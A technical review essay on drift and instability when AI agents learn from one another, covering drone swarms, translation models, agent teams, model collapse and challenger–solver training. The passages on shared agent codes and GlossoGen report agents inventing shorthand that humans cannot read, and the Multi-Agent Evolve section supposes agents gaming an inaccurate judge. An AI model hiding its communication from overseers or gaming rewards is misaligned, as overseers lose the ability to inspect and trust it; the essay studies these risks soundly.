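*Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (Bychkov, 2026) analyses a system with three learning speeds. At the lowest level, each drone adjusts its own controller every 20 milliseconds, strengthening connections between parts of the network that are active together. A middle level uses reinforcement learning every two seconds to improve how the drones coordinate, and a top level revises the drones' learning rules every 20 seconds.

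The levels form a loop. When a drone's controller changes, the drone's embedding, the list of numbers that describes it to the middle level, changes too. The coordination policy responds and sends back a signal that alters how fast the controllers learn. The top level reacts to both levels and changes the rules for the lowest one.

Bychkov limits the drift at each step and multiplies the limits. If one controller update changes the weights by at most Δ, an embedding changes by at most Lφ units per unit of weight change, and n controller updates happen between coordination updates, then the embeddings drift by at most

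Lφ × n × Δ

per coordination cycle. His assumed values are 5, 100 and 0.0001, which give 0.05. The coordination policy changes by at most another factor, here 3, for each unit of drift in the embeddings.

Bychkov then proves that the loss of performance across all three levels stays below a fixed limit if certain conditions hold. Among other things, the controllers need a term that pulls large weights back towards zero, a cap on the size of each update and sufficiently frequent coordination updates. Each top-level change must also be smaller than the distance to the nearest setting that would break one of the conditions. That distance can shrink with every update, so someone has to keep checking it. He also says that oscillation and slow wandering are still possible within the limit.

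The limits are loose. For 30 drones, the guaranteed maximum loss is 75.1, a quarter of the best possible score under his rough estimate. Bychkov then removes one condition at a time by putting different numbers into the formulas:

- Without the pull towards zero, the weights grow without limit, reaching 350 after 10,000 seconds.
- Without the cap on updates, the limit on drift rises 21-fold, from 0.05 to 1.05, and the limit on the loss rises by about as much.
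- With coordination updates every 20 seconds instead of every two, both limits rise about tenfold.

Bychkov claims in the abstract that breaking a single condition can cause unbounded growth, but only the first case shows this, and it seems to break two conditions. The weights in that calculation grow by 0.0007 per update, seven times what the cap allows. With the cap in place, they would still grow without limit, though more slowly, and the drift per cycle would stay at 0.05. In the other two cases, the limits stay finite but exceed the best possible score, so they no longer guarantee anything. A high limit does not show that performance would get worse, and Bychkov ran no simulation to test this.

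The third case also suggests that making one learner slow may not always help. In two-timescale theory, waiting helps because the fast learner settles in the meantime. Bychkov doesn't assume that his controllers settle, so the longer the middle level waits, the further they may have moved. A research agent that retrains once a quarter could face the same problem if the triage agent's summaries keep changing throughout the quarter. Bychkov's analysis leaves out communication delays.

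### Two speeds in a team of language-model agents

*TacoMAS* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-speed idea to language models. A team of agents works on a question for up to ten rounds. After every round, one model scores each agent's contribution and another writes advice into that agent's memory. After every second round, the advising model can also add or remove agents and change who passes information to whom. It can make at most two additions or removals in pairs and four changes to the connections. This limit resembles damping, which otherwise has no obvious equivalent for text, since nobody can move a prompt exactly halfway to a better one.

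TacoMAS had the highest accuracy on all four benchmarks, including 76.7% on financial analysis, where the next-best system scored 53.9%. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two speeds, and the advising model was stronger than the one the agents used. In a more relevant test, run only on the financial benchmark, Xu and colleagues varied the schedule. They report that changing the team too often made runs unstable, while never changing it kept the agents from specialising fully.

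Their mathematical analysis supports the design less than they suggest. If D is the distance from a set of good, stable teams, they prove that after an update its expected value is at most

(1 − γ)D + ε

where γ is a positive number and ε collects errors in the scores and the advice. Repeating this brings the expected distance down to about ε/γ, not to zero. If γ is 0.1, the team could stay ten times ε away, and Xu and colleagues do not establish that this is small.

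The proof also assumes that each change to the team is more likely to help than to harm, which is much of what we would want to find out. Even that may not be enough if the harmful changes do more damage than the helpful ones do good. The theorem allows the team to change after every round, which would make the two speeds the same, so it cannot explain why a slower schedule worked better.

TacoMAS also starts over with each question, so its agents don't adapt in the lasting way a co-adaptive loop requires. The schedule test is still evidence that language-model agents can perform worse when their connections change as fast as their memories, but it doesn't show whether agents that keep their lessons between tasks would settle under the same schedule.

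## What counts as runaway drift and what holds it back

Drift is movement away from a reference behaviour, usually the one the builders tested before launch. It is runaway drift if the loop itself sustains or enlarges it after the original cause has ended. For the help-desk chain, the company could keep a copy of every agent from launch day, put the same thousand messages through the old and current chains each month, and record how much the results differ.

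To show that a widening difference is runaway drift, the company has to remove whatever started the change, for instance by restoring the old penalty for long summaries, and let the agents go on learning. It should then compare differences one full trip round the loop apart, because a disturbance can grow on its way down a chain and still die out. If the difference keeps growing, the company can cut the loop by freezing the triage agent in a copy of the chain. If the growth stops in the copy but continues in the original, the loop is causing it. If the research agent keeps drifting in the copy too, its own training may be the cause.

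Five other outcomes can look like runaway drift for a while.

| Outcome | Test | Result that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded shift to a new equilibrium | Leave the cause in place and measure each trip round the loop | Each trip adds less than the one before, and removing the cause reverses the shift |
| Endless cycling | Compare the current agents with every earlier version | Old versions keep coming back |
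| Chaos | Run two almost identical copies on the same inputs | The copies soon differ widely, but both stay within a limited range |
| Slow wandering | Repeat the training several times from the same start | The copies move in unrelated directions with equal rewards, and larger training batches slow them down |
| Stable but bad equilibrium | Disturb the agents slightly, then score them on something outside their rewards | They return to where they were, and another arrangement scores better |

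These tests follow from the mathematical models, but they are hard to run because the copies need simulated customers. A growing loop also eventually reaches a limit. Summaries cannot be shorter than zero words, so a chain that was running away in spring may have settled at a stable but bad equilibrium by autumn, and a company that checked only then would miss the runaway phase.

### Codes that only the agents share

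Slow wandering can happen even when every agent does its job perfectly. Suppose the triage agent marks refund requests "A" and login problems "B", and the research agent reads the marks accordingly. If both agents swapped the two marks, customers would get the same answers and the agents would get the same rewards. With five marks for five kinds of request, there are 120 equally good codes, and a reward for joint success does not favour any of them.

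The agents are unlikely to switch codes abruptly, because an agent that switches alone loses reward, but meanings can still shift gradually. For example, the triage agent might extend "urgent" from requests that need an answer within an hour to those that need one today, while the research agent adjusts its interpretation at the same pace.

Let x be the meaning the triage agent gives to a word and y the meaning the research agent gives it, both measured as distances from the original meaning. If each agent's loss is (x − y)²/2, each one's best response is to match the other. Both links have a strength of 1, so the loop gain is 1, and every point where x equals y is an equilibrium. Suppose the agents take turns and each update misses the best response by a random error of typical size σ. After t updates, the shared meaning has typically moved σ√t, which is 10σ after 100 updates and 100σ after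 10,000. This is not runaway drift, because the movement stops when the errors stop, but nothing brings the old meaning back. An engineer reading the summaries, or a new agent joining the chain, would still assume that "urgent" means within an hour.

### Language drift in translation agents

When agents start with a human language and lose it during training, researchers call this kind of change "language drift". Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured it in a chain of two small translation models. One translated French into English, and the other translated that English into German. They first trained each model separately, then trained both together on picture captions. They rewarded the first model only for English that helped the second produce the right German, and trained the second on whatever English it received.

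They scored both steps with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Some versions added a reward for plausible English, scored by a fixed language model, or for English that matched the picture, scored by a fixed image-search model.

| Training on captions | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models | 12.38 | 24.51 |
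| Both, with the picture reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with the plausible-English reward | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with both extra rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Joint training improved the German but ruined the English. Adding the two extra rewards restored most of the English and improved the German further. These rewards act as anchors because the models that compute them stay fixed during training. They serve different purposes, since a reward for plausible English doesn't ensure that the English keeps its meaning. Lee's group points out that a model trained with only that reward could use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion.

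Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, found much the same drift using a different training method. Joint training raised the German score by 11.32 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. They then tried a repeating cycle in which a copy of the current model, the "teacher", trains briefly on the joint task and translates a batch of sentences. The original model, the "student", trains for a limited time to imitate these translations, and the next teacher starts as a copy of the student. With this method, the German score rose by 12.6 points with no loss of English.

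This result is surprising because the method has no fixed reference. Lu's group explains it by the short imitation phase, in which the student learns the teacher's regular patterns more easily than its odd ones. Supporting this, a separate language model rated the student's English as more natural than the teacher's in most cycles. The method held back the pressure to drift but didn't remove it: when the researchers stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary joint training, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept rising.

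Both papers describe the agents as adapting to each other, but it is less clear that this loop caused the drift. The main comparison by Lee's group includes a version in which only the second model learns, but none in which only the first does. If the first model's English had deteriorated just as much with a frozen partner, a single learner would have been enough to produce the drift.

### Language drift since then

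In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) show that a language model can drift without a partner. They trained three small models on school mathematics, rewarding only the final answer, and compared them with models trained to imitate written solutions. To measure drift, they showed other language models part of each model's reasoning, without the question, and asked them to guess that model's answer. For two of the three models, the reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after imitation. The third, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no difference.

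Sullivan and Koller also repeated each training run five times. In the two models that drifted, the reward-trained versions had more trouble following one another's reasoning than the imitation-trained versions did. The reward-trained versions seem to have moved in different directions, as expected if they were wandering. The experiment used one dataset and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so it gives little evidence of how fast larger models drift.

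The same paper proves that rewarding final answers does not limit language drift, whereas imitating a fixed dataset does. It also proves that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach. The proofs use a broad definition, under which drift is large if a model rarely writes things that people often write. A model could therefore count as having drifted far if it always gave the same clear explanation, or if it reasoned in ordinary English but made fewer mistakes than people do. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the change may be entirely in the answers, but argue that the reasoning would then have changed its meaning. They have not yet tested the claimed trade-off between limiting drift and reward in an experiment.

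Newer evidence also comes from pairs of language-model agents. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), one agent could see and treat a sick alien, and the other had the treatment guide. The guide changed every round, so the agents had to communicate. Their weights stayed the same, but they could learn from a record of earlier rounds, and in some runs they could also discuss their performance between rounds.

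The agents stayed close to English when they had 2,000 characters per round, but invented codes when they had 150 characters and the discussions. One pair used "@L12gA" for a gentle 12-second tone near all six of the alien's faces, starting from the left. Perplexity, which here measures how unlike English a message is, averaged about 1,700 with the tight limit and discussions, compared with 320 with plenty of space and no discussions. Different runs produced different codes. Two weaker models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, didn't invent codes, but a Llama agent that replaced one member of a stronger pair could sometimes learn the pair's code from examples.

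The length limit resembles the penalty on the triage agent's summaries, so a help-desk chain might develop a shorthand of its own. But the experiment does not show runaway drift, because each run lasted 15 rounds and the limit stayed in force throughout. To find out whether the loop sustained the codes by itself, the researchers would have to lift the limit and see whether the agents went back to English.

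People can sometimes read a private code that agents develop. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026), two frozen models from different companies played a game in which one described an object in a few symbols and the other had to pick it out. After each set of games, a separate program rewrote each model's prompt based on its scores. In some runs the models developed a shared code that also worked for new objects. People could read this code because it was written into the prompts, whereas a code stored in weights would be much harder to inspect.

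### Drifting settings in control systems

Engineers have dealt with a numerical version of this problem for decades in adaptive controllers, which retune their own settings. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) distinguishes performance error, which engineers can measure, from errors in the settings, which they can't. In a simple case, the performance error is the sum of each setting's error multiplied by the matching input.

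Suppose a controller has two sensors that always give the same reading. If one sensor's setting is 4 too high and the other's is 4 too low, the errors cancel and the controller works perfectly. Noise can therefore push the two settings further and further apart without visible effect. If the sensors then read 3 and 2, the performance error rises to 4 × 3 − 4 × 2 = 4.

Inputs that vary enough to prevent this are "persistently exciting". According to *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021), inputs Φ have this property if there are positive numbers T and α such that, for every starting time t,

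∫ Φ(τ) Φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ αI

where the integral runs from t to t + T and I is the identity matrix. In other words, every stretch of length T must contain at least a fixed amount of variation in every direction. Two identical sensors fail the test, because the difference between them never varies. A help desk could fail a similar test during a quiet season. If nobody asked for a refund for three months, the agents' way of marking refunds could change without costing them any reward, and the problem would appear only when the requests returned.

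With several learners, even varied inputs may not be enough to correct each learner's settings. *Decentralized Adaptive Control for Collaborative Manipulation of Rigid Bodies* (2020) studies robots that move an object together. Different combinations of pushes produce the same total force, so inputs that would correct a single robot's settings guarantee only that the robots' errors average out to zero. Similarly, a reward for joint success may indicate that two agents' code works without determining what either agent means by a word.

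Drift can also follow from good performance. A controller that has suppressed a vibration receives a weaker signal, so it has less to learn from. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (Paredes Salazar and Goel, 2026) demonstrated this in simulations and on a real beam. When the controller kept learning after it had quietened the beam, its settings drifted and the vibration got worse. Freezing the settings once the average vibration fell below a threshold fixed this. The update rule resumes learning if the vibration rises above the threshold again.

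An older remedy lets the settings leak back towards a reference value. *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives the update rule

new setting = σ × old setting + correction

with σ between 0 and 1, where the correction depends on the latest input and error. The reference value here is zero. With σ = 0.99, a setting that receives no corrections loses half its size every 69 updates. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) credits Ioannou and Kokotovic with introducing this kind of leakage, under the name sigma-modification.

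Leakage also pulls correct settings towards zero, so the controller keeps making small errors even if the right settings never change. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) states that the remaining error depends on the unknown setting, so engineers can't calculate it in advance. A variant called e-modification makes the leak proportional to the performance error, so the leak fades as the controller improves. According to the flight-control paper, this variant can do poorly under large, oscillating disturbances.

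### Training on generated data

Information can also disappear when a model trains on its own outputs. Suppose that 5% of real requests concern screen readers, and that each new triage agent trains on 100 example requests written by the previous version. By chance, one set might contain three screen-reader requests instead of five. The next version then learns that they make up 3% of requests, so the set it writes will contain about three, again varying by chance. Once a set contains none, later versions have no examples of them to learn from.

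In this simple model, the category has a 95% chance of eventually disappearing and a 5% chance of taking over the whole set. Either outcome takes about 40 rounds on average. Researchers call this kind of loss "model collapse". Rare cases tend to disappear first, and the outputs become more alike. The process resembles slow wandering, but it can become irreversible.

Keeping the original real data changes the result. Suppose the company trains each version on the 100 real examples together with all the generated sets so far. The second set is then half of the total, the third is a third, and so on, so each new set's random errors matter less. If v is the variance of the estimated 5% share when it comes from the real examples alone, the variance after any number of rounds is at most

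v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = v × π²/6 ≈ 1.64v

After 100 rounds, real examples are only 1% of the total, but the estimated share will still usually be close to theirs.

Accumulating data in this way limits random errors, but it doesn't stop a reinforcing loop. Suppose each version exaggerates some habit in its training data by 20%, as might happen if a reward favoured that habit, as one did with OpenAI's goblins. If each version trains only on the previous version's outputs, the habit doubles in about four rounds. If all the old data stay in the mix, the habit still grows, but it doubles only each time the total number of rounds increases 32-fold. To stop the growth, the company has to keep the share of real data constant and large enough. A share f multiplies the habit by 1.2 × (1 − f) each round, so f must be above one sixth (about 17%).

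This calculation tracks only one of a language model's many habits, but it helps explain why Sullivan and Koller's limit on drift under imitation depends on a fixed dataset. If each version imitates the previous one, the target moves, and the proof no longer limits the drift over the whole series. But recursive training doesn't necessarily damage a language. In work by Lu's group, student models trained repeatedly on generated English, and their English became easier for a language model to predict. That could mean it was more natural, less varied, or both.

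### How strong an anchor has to be

An anchor is something the loop cannot change, such as a fixed reference model or a set of verified data, that pulls an agent back. Its effect on the loop gain follows from the definition of the reflexivity matrix. In the matrix of Mahrous and Di Pietro, each entry is a sensitivity divided by a curvature, a_ij / μ_i. Now add a penalty to agent i's loss for moving away from its reference behaviour,

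(λ/2) × (distance from the reference)²

The penalty raises the curvature from μ_i to μ_i + λ but leaves a_ij unchanged, because the penalty does not depend on the other agents. Every entry in agent i's row therefore shrinks to a_ij / (μ_i + λ).

For example, if every agent in the three-agent chain with a loop gain of 1.2 has a curvature of 1, a penalty of λ on an agent divides the strength of the link into that agent by 1 + λ.

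| Anchor | Loop gain | Change in a disturbance per trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | grows 20% |
| Penalty of 0.1 on one agent | 1.2 / 1.1 ≈ 1.09 | grows 9% |
| Penalty of 0.3 on one agent | 1.2 / 1.3 ≈ 0.92 | shrinks 8% |
| Penalty of 0.1 on all three agents | 1.2 / 1.1³ ≈ 0.90 | shrinks 10% |
| One agent frozen | 0 | the loop is open |

If only one agent is penalized, the penalty must exceed 0.2 to bring the gain below one. The penalty can go on any agent, so the company could anchor whichever one it finds easiest to control. This works only because the chain has a single loop. The penalty would not reduce the gain of a second loop that bypassed the anchored agent.

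Damping cannot stabilise this loop because smaller steps don't change an agent's best response. A penalty does change it, but that advantage disappears if engineers keep updating the reference. If each agent's reference is its own latest version, a penalty of 0.1 only makes the agent move 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the way to its best response. The disturbance would still grow, though by 5.7% per round instead of 6.3%. With a fixed reference and a penalty of 0.1 on both agents, the typical distance of the shared word from its original meaning levels off at about 2.4σ instead of growing without limit.

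A gain just below one still magnifies lasting changes. Suppose a new product moves the triage agent's best response by one unit. A penalty of 0.1 on all three agents keeps the gain just below one, but the triage agent still ends up about 9.2 units from the reference. Raising each penalty to 1 lowers the gain to 0.15, and the triage agent ends up only 0.59 units away. If the new product requires one unit of change, the agent then adapts too little. A penalty resists useful changes as well as harmful ones, and it preserves any faults in the reference.

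The penalty also reduces how far agents move in response to a lasting change in loops that were already safe. In the chain with a gain of 0.4, the same lasting change moves the triage agent 1.67 units without a penalty and 1.30 units with a penalty of 0.1 on every agent.

The translation experiments give some idea of how much limiting drift can reduce task performance. Compared with unrestricted joint training, freezing the first model lowered the German score by about two points in the experiment by Lee's group and about six points in Lu's. Lu's group also tried mixing the original training data into joint training. The English still drifted when these data had a low weight, while a high weight protected the English but left the German score 3.6 points below that of the teacher-and-student method. An anchor can also help with the task, since both of the fixed models used by Lee's group improved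 the German as well as the English. These models may have supplied useful information that the translation models lacked.

No one can calculate the curvature of a language model that learns by rewriting its prompt, so the company couldn't work out the right penalty for such an agent. It could instead anchor the meanings of particular words. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes showing the same events to all the agents and approving only terms on which they rarely disagree. The agents then use only these terms for decisions that must be consistent, and the test is repeated to check whether a meaning has changed. This reduced disagreement by 72–96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. But two agents that have drifted together will still agree, so the test also needs answers from outside the loop, for example from staff who decide which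 of last year's requests were urgent.

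## Experiments with language-model agents trained together

Most experiments that train language-model agents on each other's work report only the agents' final scores, which could be the same whether performance improved smoothly or swung sharply during training. Jiang and colleagues, whose survey covers research up to early 2026, knew of no systematic measurement of whether an agent and its tools stay stable when both adapt at once.

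They propose measuring how much joint performance varies within a sliding window of training, how often it switches between rising and falling, and how quickly it settles. They describe these measures as untested. Other papers from 2026 provide some of the missing evidence by following one collapse stage by stage, comparing alternating steps of different sizes, and recording how large each agent's updates were. All the experiments in this section took place in training environments, not in chains serving real customers.

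### An alternating run that collapsed

In *JoMoHa*, Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an Engineer, which writes a harness, and a Solver, which carries out tasks under it. The harness shapes the attempts the Solver learns from, and the Engineer learns from the results which harnesses work. The researchers examined the pair most closely on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks such as cleaning a sponge and putting it on a cart.

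As a baseline, the researchers trained the agents in long alternating phases, with one learning while the other stayed fixed. They saved a Solver and a harness at each stage.

| Stage | Success with that stage's Solver and harness |
|---|---|
| Start | 83.0% |
| 1 | 90.5% |
| 2 | 78.5% |
| 3 | 48.5% |
| 4 | 31.5% |

Two of the survey's proposed measures would not have shown that this was a collapse. The variance over the whole run would be the same if the order of the scores had been reversed and the run had ended at 83.0%. Performance also changed direction only once, as it might in a healthy run with a small dip at the end.

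Because both agents changed between stages, the scores don't show which one caused the fall. The researchers therefore tested the Solvers from stages 2 and 3, each once with the stage-2 harness and once with no learned harness.

| Solver | No harness | Stage-2 harness | Effect of the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 | 82.5% | 78.5% | −4.0 points |
| Stage 3 | 48.0% | 31.0% | −17.0 points |

With the harness held fixed, success fell by 47.5 points from one Solver to the next. Without a harness, it fell by 34.5 points, which is the ability the Solver itself had lost. The other 13.0 points are lost compatibility, because the same harness lowered the earlier Solver's success by 4 points and the later one's by 17.

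The breakdown of scores by task type implies that the test had 200 tasks, so each task was worth half a point. Adding the old harness made the later Solver fail 36 tasks that it could do without the harness, and helped it with only two. Chance differences between attempts are unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

The sponge task shows how this could happen. Because of a programming error, the stage-2 harness stored the Solver's last action in one place and looked for it in another, so it could miss that the Solver had already cleaned the sponge. It kept directing the later Solver to find and clean the sponge until the attempt reached the 50-turn limit. Without the harness, the later Solver finished in 14 turns. The earlier Solver also finished in 14 turns with the faulty harness, so the error did harm only when combined with the later Solver's behaviour.

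However, the 13 points do not explain the pair's 30-point fall between stages 2 and 3 of the run itself. By stage 3 the pair was using a new harness and scored 48.5%, slightly better than the 48.0% the same Solver scored alone, so the harness was no longer doing any measurable harm. It seems that the Engineer had repaired the mismatch but the Solver had become much weaker.

So if the loop caused the collapse, it must have done so by making the Solver learn badly. Wu's group suggests that misleading guidance spoils the attempts the Solver learns from, and that the weaker Solver and the unhelpful harness could then make each other worse. They describe this as a risk and don't claim to have demonstrated it.

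### Training both agents from the same attempts

JoMoHa's own method lets both agents learn from the same attempts throughout training. It also penalises each agent for moving away from a fixed reference version of itself, which serves as an anchor. The researchers added four ways of coordinating the agents:

- Schedule repeats a cycle of two rounds in which both agents learn and one in which only the Solver does. The Solver gets extra time to adjust to the Engineer's changes.
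- Context gives information about the task and the current stage of training to each agent's critic, the model that predicts how much reward the agent will earn.
- Peer gives more weight to recorded attempts that the other agent would still be likely to produce. The weight stays between 0.5 and 2.
- ValueNorm rescales the critics' targets separately, because the Engineer writes one program while the Solver acts over many turns.

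The researchers compared the full method with versions that lacked some of its parts.

| What learns on ALFWorld | Success |
|---|---|
| Engineer only | 80.5% |
| Solver only, no learned harness | 89.5% |
| Solver only, with harnesses from a frozen Engineer | 90.5% |
| Both, without the four additions | 88.5% |
| Both, with ValueNorm | 91.5% |
| Both, with Schedule | 92.0% |
| Both, with Peer | 92.0% |
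| Both, with Context | 92.5% |
| Both, with all four | 97.0% |

Letting the Engineer learn did not help by itself. Compared with a learning Solver and a frozen Engineer, the two learners solved four fewer tasks without the four additions and 13 more with all of them. The version with the frozen Engineer reached only 91.5% at its best checkpoint. The results from using each addition alone differ by at most two tasks, so their ranking means little.

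The researchers also tested saved harnesses with Solvers from different rounds of the coordinated run. A harness saved after 48 rounds raised the success of the Solver from that round by 5.0 points, from 90.0% to 95.0%. It still helped the Solver from round 144, after the agents had learned for another 96 rounds, raising its success by 3.5 points, from 91.5% to 95.0%. The compatibility loss was therefore 1.5 points, or three tasks, compared with 13.0 points in the alternating run, which collapsed.

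This is good evidence that two language-model agents can learn together and stay compatible. It is weaker evidence about which part of the method is responsible, because the researchers did not report the same test for the version without the four additions.

### What caused the collapse?

Wu's group reports one alternating run, with no repeats or error bars, and does not say how long the phases were. The 59-point fall is far too large to be test noise, but a second run might have behaved differently. Reinforcement learning can also ruin an agent trained alone, for example by making it settle too early on a few ways of acting.

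In the control where only the Solver learned, the Solver finished at 89.5%, so training it on these tasks does not always destroy its ability. This makes an ordinary training collapse a less likely explanation, but the control can settle the matter only if it used the same learning rate and amount of training as the alternating run. The uncoordinated joint run had two learners and a complete loop, yet it finished at 88.5%. If the loop contributed to the collapse, it apparently did so only in combination with something else, perhaps the long phases.

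There is also a theoretical reason to suspect that training failed. Only one agent learned at a time, and both received the same task reward. The pair's score fell by 30 points between stages 2 and 3, so at least one training phase must have lowered it while the other agent stayed fixed. Successful training would not normally do this. The learning agent's training therefore went wrong, unless the agent improved on the training tasks but got worse on the test tasks, or failed more tasks as a result of staying closer to its reference version.

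This differs from the help-desk example, where the agents have different rewards and the service can get worse even though each agent succeeds at increasing its own reward. The collapse in *JoMoHa* is therefore poor evidence for that mechanism. It is better evidence for a different kind of loop, in which one agent's bad output makes the other's training fail.

To separate these explanations, the researchers could train three copies of the stage-2 Solver, one with no harness, one with the stage-2 harness frozen, and one with an Engineer that keeps learning. They would use the same settings for each and repeat every run several times. If all three copies declined, the Solver's training would be the cause. If only the first did not decline, a bad harness would be enough to cause the decline, even without a second learner. A decline only in the third would point to co-adaptation. Jiang and colleagues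 also recommend recording the entropy of an agent's choices, which measures how varied they are. A sudden loss of variety in the first copy would suggest an ordinary training failure.

### Alternating in smaller steps

*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also alternates between training a model and changing its harness, but in small steps. In the training phase, the model learns to imitate its own successful attempts. In the harness phase, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 inspects earlier programs and their results, then writes three candidate programs per iteration. The search tests each candidate on 256 training examples and keeps the program with the highest score so far. Claude stays fixed, so only one model learns, but that model's weights and the harness adapt to each other.

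The researchers used small Qwen models with two and four billion parameters. In the main experiment, each cycle trained the weights for 0.6 of a pass through the training data and then ran six iterations of harness search. The scores are averages over eight attempts at each test problem.

| What changes | Questions answered by searching | Competition maths | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness only | 38.29% | 0.42% | 19.82% |
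| Weights only | 38.27% | 15.42% | 22.17% |
| Both, alternating | 48.34% | 24.79% | 29.83% |

In all three domains, changing both the harness and the weights gave better results than changing either alone. The maths results suggest one reason. At first, the model nearly always ran out of space before giving its final answer, and no harness could do much about it. In one measurement, harness search alone used 46,080 attempts to raise the share of responses with a properly marked answer by 0.63 points. After a short period of weight training, a search with a tenth as many attempts raised that share by 3.54 points. Changing one part of a system can therefore make useful changes to the other possible, as well as make old settings harmful.

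Kim's group also tested the size of the steps directly, which few other experiments on language-model agents have done. They compared five fixed schedules with a version that trained the weights in one long phase and then searched for a harness in another. They also tried an adaptive version that switched phases when the training score stopped improving.

| Weight training per cycle | Harness iterations per cycle | Search questions | Maths |
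|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 of a pass | 2 | 46.63% | 16.67% |
| 0.2 of a pass | 6 | 50.09% | 28.33% |
| 0.6 of a pass | 2 | 48.84% | 17.92% |
| 0.6 of a pass | 6 | 48.34% | 24.79% |
| 1 pass | 10 | 45.93% | 24.79% |
| One long phase | One long phase | 43.02% | 15.63% |
| Adaptive | Adaptive | 52.82% | 26.46% |

One long phase of each kind did worst in both domains. Kim's group attributes this to over-optimisation, meaning that the weights became too specialised to a harness that the search later replaced. This resembles the mismatch in *JoMoHa*. In maths, part of the problem was that the harness overfitted the small training set, which can happen even when the model using it never changes. The long harness search kept improving its score on the 256 training problems, but on the test it finished only 0.21 points above weight training alone.

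The maths run with the smallest steps, at 0.2 of a pass and two iterations, became unstable, and the researchers stopped it. They say the search accepted a harness that had scored well by chance, and the model then adapted to it. In the simple theory of damping, smaller steps cannot destabilise a loop that was already stable, but that theory assumes each step goes in the right direction, and even a small step can go the wrong way if it is based on a bad measurement.

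Chance could affect the search because each candidate harness gets only one attempt per problem. A harness with a true success rate of 20% will typically score about 2.5 points too high or too low. But the researchers' explanation for why two iterations were worse than six seems incomplete. More iterations produce more candidates without retesting the leading one in the same phase, and the luckiest of 18 candidates will usually be luckier than the luckiest of six. Six iterations may have worked better mainly because Claude had more results to learn from and wrote better programs.

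These scores are also weak evidence of long-term stability, because each is the best test result from any point in its run, so a later decline would not lower it. If Wu's group had scored their alternating run this way, its result would have been 90.5%, and the table would not have shown the collapse. Picking the best test result also inflates every score somewhat. Kim's group mentions no repeat runs, and the maths test has only 60 problems, so the 3.54-point gap between the group's two best fixed schedules could be partly luck.

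The schedule comparison therefore supports using short phases to get a good model and harness, but it does not show that they prevent runaway drift. Short phases also do not guarantee the best performance. WHALE scored 80.5% on ALFWorld when Wu's group ran it, compared with 97.0% for JoMoHa.

### Challengers and solvers

Some systems use a different kind of loop, in which one agent writes problems and another solves them. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes a version for training search agents that is designed to make the questions harder over time. As the solver improves, easy questions earn the question writer less reward, so it writes harder ones, which give the solver something new to learn.

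*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of the same language model and trains one, the Challenger, to write problems and the other, the Solver, to solve them. No human supplies the correct answers. For each problem, the system collects several attempts by the Solver and treats the most common answer as correct.

This method becomes less reliable as the problems get harder. According to VentureBeat, the researchers used a stronger language model to check the answers chosen this way for the Solver's training data, and found that 79% were correct in the first iteration but only 63% by the third.

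Huang and colleagues report that the models still improved as their training data became less accurate. After three iterations, the average score on general reasoning tests had risen by 3.81 points for one eight-billion-parameter model and by 3.65 points for a three-billion-parameter model. The harder problems may still have been useful practice, but three iterations are too few to show whether the gains would continue. Huang acknowledged to VentureBeat that the falling accuracy is a fundamental problem for this approach.

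The falling accuracy alone does not show that the Solver was drifting, because even a frozen Solver would make more mistakes if the problems got harder. To separate the two effects, we would need to test the Solver from every iteration on the same problems, much as Wu's group tested different Solvers with one harness.

Training on majority answers could make errors self-sustaining. Suppose the Solver makes nine attempts at a problem, and all its wrong attempts give the same answer. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being correct, the majority is correct 73% of the time, but if the chance is 40%, the majority is correct only 27% of the time. Training would therefore tend to strengthen whichever answer was already more common. This could improve the Solver on problems it usually gets right and entrench its errors on the others. If the Challenger keeps moving towards problems that the Solver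 often gets wrong, more of the training data will come from problems where errors could become entrenched.

One way to limit drift is to anchor training to human data. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps the R-Zero loop but gives the Challenger human-written examples. It also trains the Solver on medium-difficulty problems drawn from both human and generated sets.

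*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a Judge as a third role. A Proposer writes questions, a Solver answers them and the Judge scores both. The Proposer's reward has three equal parts: the Judge's score for the question, how badly the Solver did on it, and whether the question has the required format. The Solver's reward depends on the Judge's score and the format of its answer. The Judge is rewarded only for writing its scores in the right format, not for their accuracy.

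A loop like this could easily go wrong. The Proposer could make questions difficult by making them unanswerable, and the Solver could learn to give wrong answers that an inaccurate Judge scores highly. To filter out bad questions, the system keeps only those the Judge scores at 0.7 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers report improvement for more than 250 training steps. In the best version, which started with 967 real questions without their answers, the average score over 22 tests rose from 55.33% to 59.87%. Removing the question filter reduced the overall average to 56.15%. The average fell from 43.96% to 33.14% on tests unlike the starting questions, but by only about one point on related tests, so checking only the related tests would have missed most of the harm.

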